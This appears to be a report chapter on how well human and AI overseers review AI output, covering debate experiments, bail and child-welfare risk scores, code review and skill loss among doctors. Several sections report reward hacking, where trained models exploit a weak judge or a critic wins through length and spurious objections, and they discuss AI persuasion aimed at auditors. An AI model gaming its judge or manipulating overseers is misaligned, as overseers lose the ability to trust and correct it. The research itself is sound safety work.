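Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. An organisation that wanted to replace its human judges with a cheaper AI would therefore need to test that model first.

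### Training AI systems on a judge's approval

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use the verdicts to train an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system earns a reward for answers that people approve. Some developers replace the people with another AI system. If either kind of judge tends to approve long or confident answers, the system in training can learn to give such answers instead of correct ones, which researchers call reward hacking.

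In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, training language models on human approval made them more convincing but not more correct. Human-in-the-loop evaluation in which people grade answers can therefore become less informative as developers train on the grades. Approval rises whether the system learns to solve the task or to satisfy the graders, and telling the two apart requires an independent check of the answers.

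In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic would help a weak AI judge assign rewards. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. They compared this setup with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it considered false.

The researchers scored each judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. The critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no detectable difference in the other two. A simpler prompt halved the gain in one of the three. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first criticism added nothing.

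Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why a critic helped in some pairings and not in others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of just noting it. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own after the critic had spoken. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. For human judges, the second condition may be harder to meet, because checking a criticism can require the same expertise as checking the solution.

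Neither experiment on judging trained the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using hard mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

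When the judge saw only the proposed solution, the system soon learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Rewards kept rising while the share of right answers fell. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both to propose solutions and to criticize them.

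| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the accuracy gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

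This success depended on a limit of 150 words per criticism. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. A similar project by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also ended up with critics that misled the judge with spurious objections, even though the solutions became more accurate. Word limits also have a drawback, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers could notice that the critic was exploiting the judge's bias, and correct for it, because the mathematics problems had definite answers, a check that developers training a system to write budget plans would not have.

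### An AI that out-argues experts

People are also swayed by quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

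The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

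Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still fell 4.1 points short of the AI. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The gap disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and cut its replies to an average of 51 words.

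In the last experiment, AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with its own aims could use such abilities on the people who audit it. Their experiments do not measure that danger directly. Policy proposals have no right answer, so someone who changes her mind about one has not necessarily made a mistake, and members of the public have less reason than an auditor to resist persuasion. But an overseer who depends on the AI for information faces the same large volume of arguments. Limiting the length of the AI's replies would reduce the pressure on her but might also omit facts she needs.

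Checking the AI's individual claims may not protect a judge. In the 2025 study that Relins and Birks cite, more persuasive models made less accurate claims, so a fact-checker could find errors. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a newer chatbot could persuade people even though 95.7 per cent of its claims passed an accuracy test. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect.

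## Records of human review in deployed systems

The answers people gave in these experiments didn't send anyone to jail or take away a benefit. Records from systems in everyday use show how people review recommendations when their decisions have real consequences, other cases are waiting and a manager may ask why they disagreed with the computer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise organisations for using the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without explaining what the human does. They want researchers to ask reviewers how often they override the system and how often they give in to it.

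Even a full count of overrides would not show whether the overrides were right. Experimenters usually know which recommendations are wrong, but a court never learns whether someone it kept in jail would have returned for trial, and child-abuse hotline staff rarely learn what happened in homes that nobody visited. The recommendation can also affect which outcomes people see.

### Judges who see a risk score

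Soon after someone is arrested, an American judge decides whether to release them or demand cash bail, a deposit they lose if they don't return to court. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the AI recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases where it was hidden and 24.5 per cent where it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

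Accuracy is hard to measure here because of the selective labels problem. If the judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Random assignment avoids part of this problem, as an invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, missed court | 140 | 138 |
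| Of these, came to court | 560 | 582 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released without bail. The judge released 22 more of these people in the group where she saw the recommendation, so she must have demanded unnecessary bail from 22 fewer. She also released two fewer people who then missed court. Seeing the recommendation therefore prevented 24 mistakes, although nobody can say how many she made in total.

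The trial had no group in which the recommendation took effect automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done without the judge. They still found that applying it automatically would have led to unnecessary bail for more people than the judge's decisions did. They preferred the judge's decisions if unnecessary bail was counted as about as bad as a mistaken release, or worse.

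In Utah, judges were harsher than the assessment recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the assessment recommended release, judges still demanded bail from about 80 per cent of people without seeing the recommendation and from 72 per cent after seeing it.

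Whether the recommendation improved the Utah decisions depends on how much harm bail does. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to that harm, the better the decisions made with the recommendation looked. It also depends on whether bail changes what people do. When judges demanded bail without seeing that the recommendation was release, 14 per cent of the defendants were arrested again within two years. The other 86 per cent might have avoided arrest anyway, or bail might have helped some of them do so.

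Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that mistakes did judges less harm when they could point to a lenient recommendation after a released person committed a crime. Effects of this size appear to be unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

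### The few judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 individual judges with an algorithm, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

To evaluate these overrides, the researchers had to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. They relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Suppose three judges see similar groups of people with low risk scores. One releases 70 per cent of her group, and 10 per cent of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. The others release 80 and 90 per cent, with misconduct rates of 11 and 12 per cent. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimated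 misconduct rate of 13 per cent for the whole group.

The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, her choices are compared with releasing the 80 per cent who have the lowest risk scores. Being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm therefore doesn't affect a judge's result, and she does worse only if she releases riskier people than the algorithm would.

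On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

These shares depend on extending the line correctly. Without the line, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be from 0 to 98 per cent, with the limits set by assuming that the detained people would all have behaved well or all badly. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

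The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants. A court that tracked only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

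The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, graphs release rates after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Weaker judges' release rates for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over their next few work periods, while the better judges showed no such drop.

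These results differ from those in Dane County, where the recommendation alone did worse than the judge. The two studies covered different places and algorithms, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation including how strict it was, while Angelova and colleagues held strictness constant. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. In that case, a court could keep the ranking and let people choose the cut-off for recommending bail.

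### Hotline staff who saw past a wrong score

The strongest field evidence for human review comes from a software fault in a risk-scoring tool used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The workers decided whether to send somebody to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the predicted risk that a child would need to leave home was 18 or above.

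The county later discovered that the software had been getting some inputs wrong, often recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. Workers had therefore seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced.

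| Reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Family received services, if investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| Displayed score correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If the workers had followed the score alone, they would have investigated both groups equally often. They also investigated the most serious cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The last column suggests that they were right to be concerned, because social workers often decided that the families they visited needed help.

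The workers had information that the score lacked. They had heard the caller, who might describe a child's injuries or sound unsure of the story, and they could look up the family's records in the county's database, which held the correct history even when the software had read it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A later section discusses what happens to such skills when people rely on AI.

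Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. For most displayed scores, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. They did better at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57 per cent of cases wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with that mark.

This evidence shows that workers had useful information of their own, but not that they recognised the score as wrong. A worker who hears a frightening account and sees a score of 12 may order a visit without suspecting the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the inputs, but worry that workers would then have stopped checking the database. As in the heart-sound experiment, people could correct many individual cases without noticing the system's fault.

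The study also treats the recalculated score as the correct one, although it too is only a prediction. The results of visits provide a partial check, but nobody visited the families whose cases the workers dismissed. Most of the errors were small. A county could not ethically show workers false scores about real children as an experiment, so accidents like this one may remain the best evidence of this kind.

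### Benefits and insurance claims

In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help a person could get, and people in the third group could get very little. A computer assigned the group from a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that clerks changed the group in 0.58 per cent of cases.

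No record shows which group each person should have been in, so the low override rate could in principle mean that the computer was nearly always right. If clerks caught half of its errors and never changed a correct result, a rate of 0.58 per cent would imply that the computer was right 98.8 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe of a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work. Critics attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of supervisors and the belief that a computer's result must be objective.

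Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government ended it the following year. The court objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified what personal data the system could use. It did not rule on how well the clerks had reviewed the results.

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported on a computer system that the US health insurer Cigna used to flag claims for rejection when the test or treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures that patients had already received.

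If the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files. The figure does not show how many rejections were wrong, because a simple rule can often identify a claim that the policy doesn't cover, though in that case the doctor's signature added nothing to the rule.

Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. In a separate lawsuit in Minnesota, plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care for elderly patients. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes these decisions. In February 2025 a judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed and dismissed the others. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a claim would be valid if the alleged facts were true, so neither ruling established what the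 companies did.

The Minnesota lawsuit alleges that the algorithm has an error rate of 90 per cent, because patients who appeal a refusal usually win, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Even if both figures are correct, the appeals provide little evidence of the error rate for the other 99.8 per cent of patients, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

### Review of code written by AI

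Software companies keep unusually complete records of human review. A programmer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague can comment on it, approve it or send it back before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of completed changes within a year. Ten months later, they had nearly done so, and about 90 per cent of changes carried a label crediting AI.

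Total volume grew even faster, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to roughly 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers were not working less. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

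The share of changes that entered the product stayed about the same, and the share that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If reviewers become more lenient, the share of changes they accept can stay the same even if the changes get worse. Reversals reveal only the faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. A security hole that nobody has found, or code that will be difficult to modify in two years, affects neither figure.

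When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those credited to AI were as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first review to completion. Human review fell across the company's work as a whole. Part of that fall was deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting automated tools approve changes without a person.

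Evidence from other records is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes made without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates in 332 active code repositories. Changes made with AI were typically 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap was not consistent when the comparison weighted each contributor equally. A few very active contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

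AI coding agents ask users for permission before actions such as running a command or editing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 per cent of these requests.

Careful and careless users can have the same high approval rate, so the rate alone does not prove that people are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do damage. A careful user rejects all 50, along with 20 harmless requests that looked suspicious, while a careless user rejects 70 at random, stopping only three or four of the damaging ones on average. Both approve 93 per cent of requests. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests were damaging, perhaps by planting a few.

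### Chess players with engines

Chess games, unlike bail decisions, soon produce a clear result. In freestyle chess, players may consult any computer program, or engine, before choosing a move. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 freestyle tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with their own engines. The former world champion Garry Kasparov, in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), credited their skill in directing three computers to examine positions deeply. They added little chess knowledge themselves, but they chose what the engines examined and compared the answers.

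People still seemed to help chess engines win in 2014. In a freestyle tournament that year, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016). These totals are weak evidence because they do not account for how many games each side played or how powerful its computers were.

Engines have since become much stronger. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. People can still choose the opening, decide which lines get more computing time and steer towards positions that engines may misjudge. But if both sides play almost without error, even good choices rarely change the result. The draws could therefore mean that people no longer add anything, or that what they add can no longer win games.

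The veto condition may explain why the human role shifted from correcting moves to directing the search. A player who overrides a nearly perfect engine will usually choose a worse move. Having the engine search a doubtful position for longer is much safer, because the player can keep its first choice if the longer search confirms it.

### Differences between the cases

| Case | Time per decision | Information beyond the system's | Cost of disagreeing | Feedback |
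|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Hearings under five minutes, with most decisions made beforehand | Details of charges, notes on mental health | Possible blame if a released person offends | Only for people released |
| Child-welfare hotline | Enough to consult records | The call and the correct family history | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Only for families visited |
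| Polish job centres | Little, according to critics | Conversation with the unemployed person | Possible trouble with supervisors | No reliable measure of the right group |
| Cigna's claims | 1.2 seconds, as reported | Patient's file, apparently unread | Not established | Mainly appeals |
| Code review | Under pressure as volume grew | Knowledge of the product and its users | Delay for a colleague | Later faults, if somebody finds them |
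| Correspondence chess | Days | Other engines, longer searches | None beyond the result | Every game has a result |

Of everything in the table, useful outside information best distinguishes the successes from the failures. The hotline workers had a caller's account and correct records, and the best judges made good use of facts that the algorithm ignored. But having the information was not enough, since the weaker judges saw the same kind of reports as the better ones, and a Polish clerk could talk to the person affected.

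Reviewers need time to use the information they are given, and 1.2 seconds is too little for any file. But more time helps only if there is something to find. Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and that time now rarely wins them a game.

The burden of disagreeing is harder to assess. Hotline workers often overrode the highest scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, while Polish clerks hardly ever used their power to change a result. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and approval from above can make it rational for officials to accept a system's output. The hotline may have avoided this because its staff and supervisors expected the score to be only one consideration among several. Nobody has tested that explanation, and these workplaces differ in too many other ways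 for the comparison to show whether it is correct.

Feedback in most of these jobs is poor and often one-sided, as it is with bank loans. A bail judge who hears only about the released people who commit crimes will become stricter whether or not she should. A court could correct for this by showing judges estimates like those of Angelova and colleagues, which cover the people a judge detained as well as those she released.

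## What reliance on AI does to human skill over time

The hotline workers in Allegheny County who were not misled by wrong risk scores had learned their job before the scores existed. New workers learn it with a score on the screen. Whether they will become as good at judging calls for themselves depends on how long-term use of such a system affects people's abilities.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reason for pessimism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her main argument runs as follows:

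1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, which are mostly the routine ones.
2. The operator keeps the parts that nobody could automate, and she must take over when the automation fails.
3. Skills fade without use, and she no longer does the routine work that kept hers in practice.
4. The automation usually fails when something unusual has happened, so taking over requires more skill than the routine work did.
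5. She is therefore least practised when she most needs to be good.

Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, but their successors will not. She also noted that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Her final irony is that the systems that least often need human help may require the most spending on training.

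Toma and Yusupov (2026) apply the argument to doctors in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. They expect AI to handle common cases and fail on rare ones. Doctors would then be left with only the hardest diagnoses and get less of the everyday practice that prepares them for those cases. Like Bainbridge, they argue that skill would be lost but do not measure the loss.

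### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

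| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

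Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. They also suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI. In the table, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but both figures are lower than the rate before the clinics had the system.

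A change in the patients could also have lowered both figures. The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways that the records do not show. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

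Part of the fall in detection may be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The clinic with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, at 12.1 percentage points. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors but by only 2.9 among the 14 male doctors, which is hard to explain if AI weakens skill in general. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

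Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and they may simply have paid less attention. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were shifting their effort, perhaps from searching for growths to exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study could only generate hypotheses and that trials should test them.

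### Later studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

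| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage.

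This does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The three inexperienced doctors together performed only 56 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change. They also had well over a year between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

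Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The harm might therefore be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, makes this explanation less convincing. It followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, much as in Poland, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced even seemed to improve.

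The patient groups in the Japanese study were also not clearly comparable. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in an equally large group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attributes this gap mainly to patient differences that the matching missed, and considers the research on deskilling too varied for firm conclusions. Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely over these periods, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

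### Cognitive surrender

People can stop thinking a problem through long before they lose the ability to do so. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 parts? Each machine makes one part in five minutes, so the answer is five minutes, but many people say 100.

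Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 73 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, people with a correct chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without one, and people with a wrong chatbot scored about 15 points lower. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

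Paying people for right answers and telling them immediately whether they were right made them reject more of the AI's wrong advice, though they still accepted much of it. People also accepted wrong advice when under time pressure. Those who trusted AI less, enjoyed thinking more or scored higher on reasoning tests were less likely to accept it.

These questions need only a little arithmetic, so the high rate of acceptance cannot be due to the kind of opacity the budget official faces. But the experiments measured only immediate deference, and nobody tested whether participants had become worse at such questions after using the chatbot. Someone who copies an answer to save effort may still be able to work it out without help later.

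### Learning from programs that play Go and chess

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Professional players have since improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move it would have chosen. If these were 48 and 52 per cent, for instance, the player's move was four percentage points worse than the program's.

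Human Go players made markedly better moves after AlphaGo's victory. They also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves were more likely to be good than before. This is another before-and-after comparison, but it draws on decades of games, and a sudden change in the players' natural talent is an unlikely explanation. Part of the gain may come from memorised openings. A program that rates moves also gives higher scores to players who have copied the style of similar programs.

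In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to identify chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then to teach those ideas to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the positions that followed from a line of play it preferred with those from a line it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a set of weights for these numbers, most of them zero, that gave the preferred line a higher total.

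Suppose three numbers describe a chess position, and the preferred line of moves leads to (5, 2, 1) and the rejected one to (3, 2, 4). Weights of (1, 0, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, so the preferred line scores higher. If the same weights score good lines above bad ones in many other positions, they may represent a general idea about chess.

The researchers kept only ideas that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and then use to choose better moves in new ones. The ideas also had to match patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, since people probably knew the others already.

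Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first, although some improved much more than others. Because there were only four players and no comparison group, the gain could partly reflect practice with this type of puzzle. The experiment also did not show whether the lessons lasted or helped the grandmasters win games.

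People can learn from a system and still be unable to oversee it. Professional Go players are better than they were in 2015, but the best programs are still far stronger, so when a player and a program disagree about a move, the player is usually wrong.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage is already happening to people who supervise AI agents. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment.

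The research that Mitchell and colleagues cite does document bad habits. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Programmers also describe getting tired of approving one request after another. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker connectivity between parts of the brain. But writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent, and the weaker connectivity may only mean that the model left people with less work to do.

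None of this evidence compares an overseer's ability before and after months of supervising agents, so the claim of lasting damage is an inference from Bainbridge and from studies of other technology. The claim also combines problems that need different remedies. A break cures tiredness, and a good briefing can help an overseer who has lost track of what an agent is doing, but neither restores a lost skill.

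Mitchell and colleagues also infer a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat her approvals as evidence of success and train the agent on them, the agent will produce more such plans, which she will examine even less. Earlier experiments support the training step, since training on human approval made language models more convincing but no more correct. It is not known whether tired overseers set off the whole loop in practice, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential".

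They propose several kinds of support:

- **During a review**, the overseer records her own view before seeing the agent's, answers questions such as what assumption her approval rests on, and reviews related actions together instead of one at a time.
- **To monitor reviews**, the organisation plants errors and checks whether she spends more time on more complex work.
- **To protect her skills and attention**, it schedules regular work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.
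- **In designing her job**, it removes productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and does not appoint anybody who benefits from approval.

Nobody has tested these measures together, and the evidence for recording one's own view first is mixed, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Planted errors seem the most useful, because they can reveal a decline whatever its cause. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff.

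### When people learn and when they decline

The Go players and grandmasters chose a move themselves, found out what a stronger player would have done, and then had to play without help. For the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, the AI marked polyps while they were still looking. They found more polyps with the AI, but showed no clear improvement once it was gone. Working alongside a good system therefore does not seem to be enough to learn from it.

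Working regularly without AI is an obvious safeguard, but it may not be enough. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The Polish doctors also worked without AI on many days, yet their detection rate fell. If that fall was real, one reason may be that practice preserves a skill only when people can see their mistakes. Nobody tells a doctor about a polyp she has missed, whereas a Go player can look up a bad move that evening. This is a conjecture, because no study has varied practice and feedback separately, and professional Go players also have unusually strong reasons to study.

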